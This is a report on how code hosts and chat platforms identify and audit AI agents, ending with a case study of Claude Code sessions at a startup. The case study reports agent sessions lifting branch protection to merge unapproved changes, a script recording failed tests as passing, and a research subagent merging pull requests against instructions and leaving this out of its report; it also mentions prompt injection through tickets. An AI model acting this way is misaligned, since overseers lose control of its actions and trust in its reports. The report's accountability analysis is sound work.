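# How Collaboration Platforms Should Represent AI Agent Identity, Delegation and Accountability

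## How platforms record who did what

Collaboration platforms are online services where groups of people keep and change shared work. GitHub and GitLab host source code, Slack carries team conversations, Microsoft 365 holds documents and mail, and Linear tracks bugs and tasks. Each keeps a record of who did what. The platform uses the name in that record to decide whether an action may go ahead and whether an approval counts. Colleagues use it to see whose work they are reading, and investigators use it to find the person to call when something has broken.

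AI agents now work on collaboration platforms alongside people. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, often many in a row, to carry out a task. It may write a code change and submit it for review, comment on someone else's change, edit a ticket or post in a channel. Nobody has yet settled how platforms should record these actions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public basic questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses. The project is run by NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, whose web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work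 as "Soliciting Comments" in November 2026 ("SI", for super intelligence, is the center's newer label for AI). Meanwhile, platforms have had to make their own choices, mostly by adapting parts they designed for people and simpler software.

### Accounts, tokens and logs

An account is a platform's lasting record of one user, containing a name, a profile, a set of permissions, and a history of actions. On GitHub, every person signs in to a user account, and GitHub attributes actions such as opening an issue or reviewing a change to that account. Companies have organization accounts, which own repositories (a project's code and its history), but nobody can sign in as an organization. Members sign in as themselves, and GitHub records whatever they do to the company's code under their individual accounts.

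Software has needed access to collaboration platforms for years, and platforms have allowed it as an exception. GitHub describes user accounts as "intended for humans" but lets people create one for automation, which it calls a machine user. GitHub sounded more reluctant in older documentation for its self-hosted edition, where it told customers they could give a robot an account "if necessary".

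GitLab has a separate category of account for software, the service account. GitLab's *Service accounts* states that these accounts cannot sign in through the web interface and that membership lists label them as service accounts. A service account has limited access until somebody adds it to a group or project, and it can have a different role in each. GitLab suggests using service accounts for scheduled processes and for integrations whose credentials must survive changes in the team. However, GitLab's *Standardized machine identity* (2025), a design proposal from February, counted more than ten types of bot account on the platform, which different teams managed under inconsistent permission policies.

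Before a platform allows an action, it has to confirm who or what is making the request (authentication) and determine what that party may do (authorization). *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction in nearly the same words. The distinction matters because a platform can get one right and the other wrong. It may correctly identify an agent but allow it far too much, or enforce tight permissions on a caller it has mistaken for somebody else.

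People usually log in with a password or a passkey. Software presents an access token, a string issued by the platform that proves what its holder may do. Anyone who has the most common kind of token can use it, so the platform can tell that the token is valid, but not whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. Tokens normally expire. A GitLab service account's token lasts 365 days by default, unless the installation allows tokens without an end date.

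A token can also carry a scope, a list of the kinds of action it permits. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that scopes can only restrict a token's access, never extend it beyond that of the person who authorized it. How much they restrict it depends on how finely the platform divides its scopes, and some are broad. GitHub's "repo" scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, as well as access to invitations, collaborators, team memberships and an organization's projects. GitHub advises developers to build on a newer type of application with finer permissions. But even fine permissions only specify kinds of action and where they can be taken. None of GitHub's scopes limits a token to whatever is needed to fix a particular bug, which is roughly what a person has in mind when handing that task to an agent.

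The last of these parts is the audit log, the record of actions that a platform keeps for administrators and investigators. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, each entry shows details including the actor, the action, the repository, the affected user, the country and the time. Only an organization's owners can open the log, which covers the past 180 days. GitHub now says the actor filter finds events by "the person or agent that performed the action", and gives Copilot, its own AI assistant, as an example of an agent.

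### How a change gets into shared code

Much of the argument about agents concerns code, because code hosts have the most formal procedure for accepting one contributor's work into a shared product. The procedure centers on the pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. It is a proposal to merge changes from one branch, a separate line of work on the same code, into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual sequence, in which an author creates a branch, commits changes to it, opens the pull request, discusses it with colleagues and revises it, and then somebody merges it. Merging adds the changes to the target branch, which is often the one the company builds its releases from.

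Before a pull request is merged, a reviewer can comment on the changes without taking a position, approve them, or request further changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Anyone who can read the repository can review. An approval signals that the changes are ready to merge, but by default it is advisory, and a team can merge without it.

Branch protection makes the advice binding through rules that administrators attach to an important branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes many such rules. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals from people with write access, or approval from a designated owner of the affected code. They can also require automated tests to pass. They can have GitHub discard earlier approvals when the author pushes new changes, and they can require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person who pushed.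 People with administrator rights are exempt from these rules by default, but the team can switch on a setting that applies the rules to them too.

The rule about the last person to push applies separation of duties, the principle that no one person should both make and approve a change, which banks and auditors have long relied on. A platform can only compare the account that pushed with the account that approved, so the protection depends on how well accounts correspond to people.

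### How an application gets permission

An agent that works on a platform needs a token, which it usually gets through OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which people gave applications their passwords. An application stored the password, could do everything the account owner could do, and kept that power until the owner changed the password, which also cut off every other application.

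Suppose an engineer wants a coding tool to work on her repositories. With OAuth, in the form most people meet, it goes like this:

1. The tool sends her to the platform's own authorization page, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. She signs in to the platform there, so the tool never sees her password. She reads the list and consents.
3. The platform sends the tool a temporary code. The tool returns the code together with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.
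4. The tool attaches the token to each request. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers the action, and then carries out the request or refuses it.

Once the engineer has consented to an application and a list of scopes, the application can "perform actions on your behalf, such as reading or modifying data", according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. She consents only once, and she will not see the later requests unless the tool or the platform shows them to her.

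Hardt also provides for software that acts on its own behalf. The software proves its identity and receives a token for its own resources or for resources that someone has arranged for it to use. No person consents when it receives the token.

Agents fit into this system fairly easily, at least at first. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, treats an agent as a client application subject to the same principles as any other. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI models to outside tools, relies on OAuth as its main method of authorization. But OAuth does not specify which name the platform records afterwards. When an application uses a token it holds on a person's behalf, the platform's designers decide whether the entry appears under the person's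 name, the application's name or both.

### Who stands behind an agent's action

For example, Dana is an engineer who can write to repositories A and B. Her company uses a coding agent. If the agent has its own account, that account can write to A and a third repository, C. Dana asks the agent to fix a bug in A. The agent starts a subagent (another agent that does part of the task), opens a pull request in A, and posts a message about it in the team's channel.

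Several parties had a hand in that pull request, and each controlled something different.

| Party | Who it is in Dana's case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Dana, who gave the agent the task | The instruction |
| Operator | Whoever runs the agent and holds its credentials: Dana on her laptop, her company's infrastructure team, or an outside firm that hosts the agent | The credentials and the running process |
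| Deploying organization | Dana's company, in whose workspace and for whose purposes the agent acts | Which agents may work there, and with what access |
| Agent vendor | The company that makes the agent as a product | The software around the model, including its tools and standing instructions |
| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying AI model | How the model tends to behave |
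| Platform | The code host, and separately the chat service | Permission checks and the record |

One person or organization can hold several of these roles. A model developer that sells and hosts its own agent is the developer, vendor and operator. An engineer who runs a free agent on her own machine is both requester and operator. The example also involves two platforms, each with its own accounts and log, so the pull request and the channel message may well be recorded under different names.

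People often use "attribution" and "accountability" interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. Attribution is the platform's record of who performed an action. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain the action and bear its consequences. When a person types her own commands, the two nearly coincide. An agent can appear in a log as the actor, but it cannot lose its job or pay damages, so attributing an action to an agent does not identify who is accountable for it.

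### When an account no longer stands for a person

All these parts rest on the assumption that an account represents a person and that whatever happens under the account is what that person decided to do. Machine users and service accounts don't fully fit this assumption, but they have done little harm. A nightly build script does what its author wrote, and anyone who wants to know why it did something can read the script.

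Agents break the assumption because the person and the software both contribute decisions. According to South, a button click or submitted form is a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check later. An agent, by contrast, may receive a loose sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned document, and has to work out from it both what to do and how far its authority extends. Dana asked for a bug fix, but she did not choose which files to change, word the message to the team or decide that the job needed a subagent. It would be odd to say that she did those things or that she had nothing to do with them.

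In October 2025, South observed that systems commonly log an agent's call on a user's behalf in a form indistinguishable from the user's own action. The wording of GitHub's audit log suggests that some platforms have since begun to mark the difference. An agent in a shared codebase or chat channel may also take instructions from several people with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports this.

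South and colleagues want the service receiving a request to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether the agent has permission for the particular action. A record needs more than one account name to show all of this.

Platforms can use one of three designs. The agent can use Dana's account and credentials, so the platform identifies only Dana. It can have its own account, with permissions that an administrator grants separately. Or it can hold a credential that names both Dana and the agent, so the platform can check and record the two together. Dana and the agent's account both have access to repository A, but only Dana has access to B and only the agent's account has access to C. The design therefore determines which of the three repositories the agent can change while it works on her bug, and whose name her colleagues see on the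 pull request.

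## What an agent's identity identifies

If the code host gives Dana's agent its own name, somebody has to decide what the name refers to. "The agent" that opened her pull request could be the AI model, the product her company bought, that product as her company configured it, the run that started when she asked for a fix, or the subagent that did part of the work. Each of these can have an identifier, and an investigator would learn something different from each.

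| What "the agent" can mean | In Dana's case | What people learn from its identifier | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One version of the AI model that the coding agent runs on | Which trained system produced the output | Its instructions and tools, and who was running it |
| The vendor's product | The coding agent as the vendor sells it to every customer | Which software sent the request, and which company makes it | Which customer was using it, and how that customer had set it up |
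| The configured agent | The agent as Dana's company set it up, with access to A and C | Which of the company's agents acted, and what access it had | Which run it was, who asked for it, and which model it used that day |
| The session (one continuous run on a task) | The run that began when Dana asked for the bug fix | Which actions belong together, and which request started them | Whether the request covered each action |
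| The subagent | The helper that the session started | Which part of the run performed the action | Which session started the helper, unless the record links the two |

A record that names only the model is of little use to an investigator. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, points out that two deployments of the same model have the same identity at that level, even if they behave differently. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses and test results, but a model card doesn't prove that the running model is the one it describes. The survey places most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configuration. An attacker can insert instructions into the agent's standing prompt, steal its credentials or abuse its tools without changing the model.

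One token or log entry may carry several of these identifiers, so people can easily read too much into it. Bu (2026) lists some common mistakes in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. One is to treat an account identifier as evidence that a particular live agent is acting. Another is to treat an unbroken session as evidence that somebody delegated authority. Bu wants the designers of agent protocols to specify, for every such claim, who verifies it, how recent it has to be and what happens if the check fails.

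### A piece of software or a running copy

An OAuth client identifier can refer to a product or to a single running copy of it. An application receives the identifier at registration and uses it to identify itself to the platform. If a vendor registers its coding tool once, the copy on Dana's laptop presents the same identifier as every other copy. Alternatively, each copy can register itself when it runs and receive its own identifier, an option that *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026) counts among the useful parts of existing standards. The platform can't tell from the identifier alone which kind it has received.

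The OAuth and workload identity working groups discussed the problem in a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) reported on the discussion in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* and conceded that people in her field had "not always been terribly precise" about the distinction. The imprecision mattered less when every copy of an application did much the same thing. But two copies of an agent can have different instructions and histories, and an attacker may have hijacked only one.

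Workload identity identifies a piece of running software, which can be a process, a container or one instance of a service. The best-known scheme is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). A workload requests a credential from an issuing service, which checks properties of the workload, such as the machine it runs on. If they match what the administrators have specified, the issuer provides a short-lived certificate or signed token. Other services verify the issuer's signature before they accept the workload. Nobody has to store a long-lived password in the software. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group is working on standards for workloads that call one another across different systems, and its architecture extends the model to agents.

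In their survey of standards, Otsuka and colleagues rate only SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production use. They also stress that the credential proves only that a trusted process is calling, not what the process will do next. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, adds that workload identity shows which service is calling better than it shows on whose behalf, and suggests combining it with tokens that name both the agent and the person.

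Workload credentials leave two further gaps for a collaboration platform. First, administrators often give every copy of a service the same SPIFFE name, although each copy holds its own key, so the platform must still choose whether to identify the software or the copy. Second, a workload credential identifies a process, which may serve several sessions at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may batch the computations of several running agents on the same hardware. A vendor's server could therefore be working for Dana and for a stranger at another company at the same time, with one workload credential for both.

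### An identifier for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifying the session directly. The unit it identifies is an instance, defined by an initial user and a history of interaction, so one conversation with a chatbot is roughly one instance. Each identifier would take the form system:instance. All instances of the same system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance.

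The ID would contain or link to attributes, which could cover the instance's behavior (incidents it has been involved in), its properties (test results, for example), its context (its standing instructions and stored memory) and its relationships to other instances. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the AI system include only a document describing the system, a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors (the instances that created it) and descendants (those it has created).

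When a user reloads a saved session, the instance should keep its old ID, because the earlier activity still helps explain its behavior. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch needs its own ID linked to the original, since the two can now behave independently.

Such an ID is reliable only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the instance that presents it. Existing cryptography can help with all three. The recipient must also trust the author, which is the difficult part on a collaboration platform. GitHub receives a stream of requests and can't tell where one session ends and the next begins, so it has to rely on the operator to report this. Chan and colleagues left open how somebody who runs an agent on her own laptop would issue IDs. They also conceded that a user can break the chain of ancestors by copying the inputs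 of an old session into a new one. They recommended limited experiments in settings where AI systems can do a lot of damage.

The 2025 paper compares these IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which let an administrator find and restrict one running program. An OAuth token can help attribute an action on one service, but Chan and colleagues point out that it cannot connect an agent's activity on different services, or a subagent's activity to the agent that started it. Both limits apply to Dana's bug fix, which involved a channel message and a subagent. The paper treats the link to a person or company as separate infrastructure, called identity binding. This means authenticating the person's or company's legal identity and then connecting it to the agent or its actions, much as license plates connect cars to drivers.

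### Three hard cases

Suppose the vendor moves the company's agent to a new model but keeps the account's name. Colleagues who had learned when to trust the agent's changes are now reading another model's work, and the agent keeps its access to A and C although nobody decided that it should. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the identifier. They would do the same when somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further), and would link the new identifier to the old. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stricter approach that treats the agent's program code as its identity, so that substituted code fails a cryptographic check.

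Both proposals suit a stranger who meets an agent on the open internet better than a team that has worked with one for a year. If the account changed with every model release, administrators would have to grant access again each time, and the agent's history would be split across old accounts. Checking only the program's code would also miss a change of model if the program calls the model over the network. It seems better to keep the account and record the model version separately. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, takes roughly this approach. It gives each system a permanent identifier and a record with separate fields for the agent's name, the base model and version, and the human operator. A code host would have to record the version for each session, because a single profile field would show only the current model. Somebody also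 has to keep the information accurate. Chan and colleagues observed in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

Suppose Dana and a colleague start sessions at the same time, both under the agent's account. One session reads a ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions (a prompt injection) and starts pushing harmful changes, while the other carries on normally. In the log, both sessions' actions appear under the same account. If every action carried a session identifier, an administrator could pick out the hijacked session's changes and leave the rest alone. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared keys, which can make even two different agents impossible to tell apart.

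The last case is a subagent that outlives its parent. Ten minutes after Dana's session ends, a subagent that the session started to run tests pushes another change. If the log shows only the subagent's identifier, nobody can trace the change to Dana, and if it shows only the parent's, it attributes the change to a session that had already ended. Links between ancestors and descendants solve this, provided the platform keeps the parent's record for at least as long as any subagent can act.

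A link does not show whether the subagent still had permission. Bu lists that as a separate claim to check, alongside who is acting and who authorized the task. Kalyanasundaram argues that when an organization retires an agent, it should also remove the identities and delegated permissions of that agent's subagents. This helps when the whole agent is withdrawn, but sessions end more often, and a team may well want a long test run to continue after the parent has finished. The operator or the platform has to choose whether subagents keep their permissions when the parent's session ends, and the record should show which rule applied.

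### The state of NIST's project

NIST has not yet published guidance on which of these levels a platform should record. Its February 2026 concept paper (NIST, 2026) asked for comments by April 2 on how to identify, authorize and audit agents, on non-repudiation (evidence that prevents a party from later denying an action), and on defenses against prompt injection. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. It also started a blog series in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), which drew on the comments, warned against returning to outdated security practices, and urged organizations to build on existing identity standards. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

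The description of the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* mentions a planned NCCoE project to demonstrate the technology. In November, however, the center's page left open whether a demonstration would be the best output, and a draft project description was still to come.

### One @claude or many

GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* sets out the options the company considered for what to call its agents. At the time, a team that wanted to use an outside agent had to create a service account for it by hand. This required a maintainer's permissions, and the account worked only within one group (a collection of related projects).

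Under the first option, GitLab would create one account for the whole installation. Somebody registers an agent and reserves the name @claude for it, and people in any project can then add it and mention it by that name. The name is easy to remember and find. But any user could claim @claude first, either to impersonate the real agent or to keep others from using the name. And if an attacker compromised the mechanism that lets the account act with people's permissions, the damage could reach every user of GitLab.com.

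Under the second option, each group would have its own account, with a name like @claude-myproject. If an account were compromised, the damage would stay within its group, and the accounts would fit GitLab's existing permission system. But people would have to remember a different name in each group, and an agent would be harder to find from outside the group.

For its first version, GitLab chose something close to the second option. When a group's owner adds an agent from a catalog, GitLab automatically creates a service account whose name combines the group's name, the agent's name and a unique identifier. A maintainer then adds the agent to individual projects, where developers can mention it or assign work to it. This seems the right choice for an account that can change code, because a takeover that affects every customer would be far worse than the daily nuisance of a clumsy name. An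 interface can also display a short label next to the full name.

The choice also determines what the account identifies. A global @claude looks like the name of Anthropic's model, but anyone could have registered it. The group's account identifies one agent in one organization's workspace, the level at which administrators grant access. It doesn't identify the model version or the session. GitLab also requires its audit trail to record the specific agent, the time and context of each change, and the user who started the agent. The requirement doesn't include the model version, so a team that wants to know which model wrote a change will need another field.

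### What an identifier exposes

A more detailed record also reveals more about the people who use agents. Flanagan argues that a service may only need to know what an agent is authorized to do, which it can establish without learning who authorized it. Knowing which agent has arrived also doesn't settle whether to let it in, as Reyzelman (2026) observes in *Intent, Not Identity* about the identity systems now being built for the web.

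Flanagan worries most about what outsiders could piece together. A person's visits to airline websites suggest that she may be planning a trip, but her instructions to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. No single service needs all of this, but an identifier that stays the same across services would let somebody assemble it. Chan and colleagues raised similar concerns in 2024. The times and details of an agent's activity might reveal something about the user, even though the identifier alone does not. Attackers could steal the operator's table of which ID belongs to which user, and governments could demand it. Once IDs exist, there may also be pressure to attach more information to them.

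In a workplace, naming Dana on a pull request in a private repository gives the company almost no new information, because she signed in with a company account and her employer already logs what she does there. Her colleagues also need to know who asked for the change so that they can talk to her about it. But linking the pull request to the full session would reveal her instructions as well as her identity. Her colleagues could then read an email thread she had forwarded to the agent, or a half-formed question she would never have asked in the team's channel.

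The reply fails in public repositories, where anyone can read the record. Suppose Dana also contributes to an open-source project under a pseudonym, using the same agent. If the agent has one identifier everywhere, a stranger can connect the pseudonym to her employer. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. The reply also fails for guests, such as contractors whom companies invite into their repositories and chat channels. A contractor may bring an agent that another firm runs, and two clients who see the same agent identifier could discover that they share a contractor. One of Flanagan's own examples is a person looking for a new contract who would rather her current clients didn't know.

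A platform can limit the exposure and still keep the link between agent and person because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the link need not be public. The platform could show outsiders only that the agent is linked to a real person, and let authorized people see the name when they have a reason to. It could also give the agent a different identifier in each organization, so that clients couldn't match the agent by comparing identifiers. GitLab's group accounts already do this to some extent, although an account name that includes the group's name could still reveal Dana's employer if it appeared in a public project.

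## Agents that use a person's account

An agent's identifier is useful only if the platform detects the agent. When an agent works through Dana's account, the platform usually doesn't. If the agent opens a pull request, the platform receives a valid credential for Dana's account and records that she opened it.

The technical term for this is impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the internet standard for trading one token for another. It says that when A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context", so whoever receives A's request can't tell that it didn't come from B. The term doesn't imply deceit, since B may have set up the arrangement herself. Under delegation, by contrast, A keeps its own identity and acts openly as B's representative.

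Under the definition, A's rights may cover only some of B's powers, last only an hour or work only once. A narrower credential can therefore reduce the damage an agent could do without making the agent any more visible.

Jones and colleagues describe a server that deliberately issues such a token. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually instead gets access by using a login already stored on the machine.

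### How an agent inherits a login

Suppose Dana runs a coding agent on her laptop, where she signed in months ago to GitHub's command-line tool, which lets people use GitHub through typed commands. The tool has a login command, and it also accepts a token from an environment variable, a setting that programs started from the same terminal normally inherit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what a coding agent can do in such a terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." When the agent has fixed a bug, it runs the command that opens a pull request, the tool attaches Dana's credential, and GitHub records her as the author. Dana started the agent in her usual working environment, but neither she nor an administrator ever decided to give it her account.

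Dana might instead give the agent a personal access token, which she creates in GitHub's settings. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds. A "classic" token gives access to every repository Dana can reach in her organizations, plus her personal ones. A "fine-grained" token can be limited to particular repositories and permissions, and an organization can require that it approve the token first. Dana could therefore create a token that works for repository A but not B. However, fine-grained tokens can't yet be used across several organizations, or to contribute to a public repository where she isn't a member, so some people still need the classic kind. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends its newer type of application instead.

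Browser sessions give an agent the most access. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that the agent opens tabs in the user's browser and shares its login state, so it can use any site the user is signed in to. It may ask permission before acting on a site, and the user can then allow all its actions there for the session. It pauses at a login page or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out software) and leaves that step to the user. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, which by default asks before it uses each new website. Permission covers the whole website, so if Dana allows the agent onto the code host, she lets it into both A and B.

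Token scopes don't help here, because the agent clicks the same buttons Dana would. South points out that these agents bypass the authorization controls on software interfaces and that websites can hardly tell their actions from the user's. OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns users that sites may treat an agent's clicks and form submissions "as coming from your account".

The agent's maker can add its own checks. Claude Code can ask Dana before every file edit and command, or it can have a classifier review most actions in the background and block the risky ones. Recent versions use the classifier by default in terminal sessions. These checks all run on Dana's side, so the code host receives only the requests that got through. A request looks the same to the host whether Dana confirmed it, the classifier allowed it or she typed it herself. Claude Code credits the agent in a line it adds to commits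 and pull requests, but Anthropic lets users change or remove that line.

### The case for sharing an account

Developers have long let software act under their names. When a formatting tool rewrites a thousand lines, the commit carries the name of the engineer who ran it. Few people would give the formatter its own account, because the engineer chose to run it and is responsible for the result. Someone who sees agents the same way will think that a separate name on the pull request only gives the engineer an excuse ("the agent did that") and makes it harder for colleagues to find the person responsible.

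Using a person's account is also practical because nobody has to create an account for the agent, decide what it can access, or remember to delete it later. The agent can't do anything its user can't, and GitHub explains that a personal token stops working if the user loses access to the resource. If the agent had a separate account, Dana might be able to get around her own limits by asking it to change something in repository C.

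When the agent works on Dana's bug fix, it can change A and B but not C, and the platform records its actions as Dana's. This puts B at risk even though the bug has nothing to do with it. Dana has access to B because somebody trusted her to know what it is for and to leave it alone while working on something else. The agent has the same access, but nobody has made that judgment about the agent, which might follow an instruction planted in a ticket. The user's permissions limit what the agent can do, but they are far too broad for most tasks. A fine-grained token would narrow the agent's access, but only if Dana makes the effort to create one.

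The argument from ownership works well for code that Dana reads before she submits it. She can adopt the agent's change as her own and defend it in review, so it is fair to submit it under her name. The argument fails when an agent approves a change in Dana's name without her looking at it, because an approval means only that somebody considered the change and found it acceptable, and Dana has made no such judgment.

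### What happened at Bashi AI

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured the extent of this at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers' financial documents. Its clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls. SOC 2 calls for a company to authorize, test and approve its changes. It doesn't require a second reviewer, but Bashi AI chose to offer one as evidence. A change could enter the main branch only if it passed a required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's.

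Three people worked on the code. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and relayed approvals, and others built features or started subagents for single steps. None of the agents had its own identity. Manji's sessions all used his GitHub login, which the paper calls the lead account and which could also change the branch protection rules. The two engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins.

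The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji took reviews, commits, test runs and merges from GitHub's records and compared them with the saved transcripts of his own Claude Code sessions. He searched the transcripts for every command that approved or merged something and matched each one to the event that followed on GitHub. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were right. The transcripts go back only to September 14 because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

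He associated 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line crediting an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker, but he associated them with agents because they came from the lead account, which sessions used for nearly everything. He could check that inference against transcripts for 342 pull requests, and a session had issued the command to open 330 of them. Of the rest, a dependency bot opened 63, and 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker, though the missing marker doesn't show that a person wrote them.

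Then he checked each merge for the evidence the audit would rely on, which was an approval by someone other than the author and a passing test. Both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact version merged. The table leaves out the dependency bot.

| Period | Merges | With both approval and test |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
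| Enforced, from October 3, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

By this measure, the rule worked perfectly on the main branch once the team stopped suspending it. But from September 28 onward, which Manji calls the gated phase, the lead account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues, and an agent session submitted every approval. Most approval commands ran a script that first confirmed all automated checks had passed. Agent sessions also issued or set up nearly all of the account's 317 merges in that phase.

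Of the 263 merges into the main branch in the enforced period, 71 (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through a person's account. In 57 of those 71, markers in the change showed that an agent had also worked on it for the engineer. GitHub showed these 57 merges as one person checking another's work.

The other 192 merges relied on an engineer's approval, and the lead's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. These merges aren't a clean human comparison, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and one engineer told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. GitHub records this human check the same way as an approval that no person considered. Even in a team of three, colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether a colleague or an agent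 had prepared a pull request. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they knew, the engineers answered 2 and 3.

### Sessions that changed the rules

The lead account could administer branch protection, so every session that used the account could too. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it. Over the next two hours, that session and its subagents used administrator rights to merge nine pull requests, then restored the rule. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

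On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From September 30, during an emergency security fix, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on immediately afterwards. Of the 18 merges in the transition period that lacked the proper evidence, 14 received approval later and four never did.

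With enforcement off, the merge script was the only check left. On October 1, it read a summary status instead of the required test's result and recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the fourth was merged before any run of the test had started.

Agent sessions issued every protection change Manji found in the transcripts, although the transcripts wouldn't show any he made by hand on the website. He classes those from September 29 onward as deliberate exceptions, so the sessions that made them weren't necessarily defying anyone. One subagent did disobey its instructions. On August 19 the lead started it for research and told it to take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and Manji found out from a routine query. He and his sessions later wrote down 45 standing corrections for agents. Software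 fully enforced only three, and 35 existed only as text that a later session might not read. Since October 3 branch protection has blocked unapproved merges into the main branch, but a session whose instructions forbid merging can still merge an approved pull request as the lead.

The seven fast merges happened on October 14. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below, with only the bottom one leading to the main branch. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. The coordinating session then ran a single command that merged the upper seven downward, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so six of the seven were merged in a version that the engineer hadn't approved and the required test hadn't run on. The tests for those six started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed.

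This broke no rule. Branch protection covered only the main and production branches, and the team had always planned to check the combined change at the end. When that change (1,325 lines in 56 files) reached the last pull request, GitHub discarded the old approval, the engineer approved again, the test passed and the change was merged. But the history lists the technical lead as merging seven pull requests in under a minute, when he merged none of them himself.

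Manji concedes that a person could have done the merges just as fast by typing a loop of commands. But that person would have known that she did them. Here the agent planned and carried out the merges, and the platform credited them to someone who may have been doing something else at the time.

### Nobody recorded the decision

The platform's records showed which account approved each version and when, and the transcripts showed which of those approvals a session had submitted. Neither showed who had decided that the change was acceptable.

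Manji, the lead, kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself. He writes that some carried a decision he had made, which a session merely relayed, and that he left others to sessions he had told to look hard for faults. The transcripts contain the reviewing session's assessment of a change, but they can't show whether he read the change as well. He concludes only that nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 merges, since a person may have decided some of them.

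Even when a platform records a person's decision, it can lose some of the detail. In October, one of the engineers approved two pull requests that agents had built, "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that could otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. The lead account then merged both pull requests before anyone had met the condition.

By the cutoff date, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product, so they are within the scope of an audit. Manji expects an auditor to assume the approvals are his own, and he intends to disclose how his team made them. An auditor with only GitHub's records would have no reason to ask how the approvals were made.

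### How much one startup can show

The study covers one repository and three people, with two weeks of data from the enforced period. Manji directed the agents he was studying, held the administrator rights and chose which incidents to describe. Claude helped him analyze the data and write the paper, though he says he checked every figure. The engineers who answered his questions work for him. No auditor has yet tested his controls, so he can only predict how an auditor would judge them.

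These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The gate results come from GitHub's own records, and another engineer could repeat the calculation. The descriptions of how the incidents happened are less reliable, since they draw on transcripts from one machine and on a change log that agents helped to write and that contained the false results of October 1. The 27% figure reflects the habits of one technical lead and shouldn't be used as an estimate for anybody else, since a lead who approves everything by hand would score zero.

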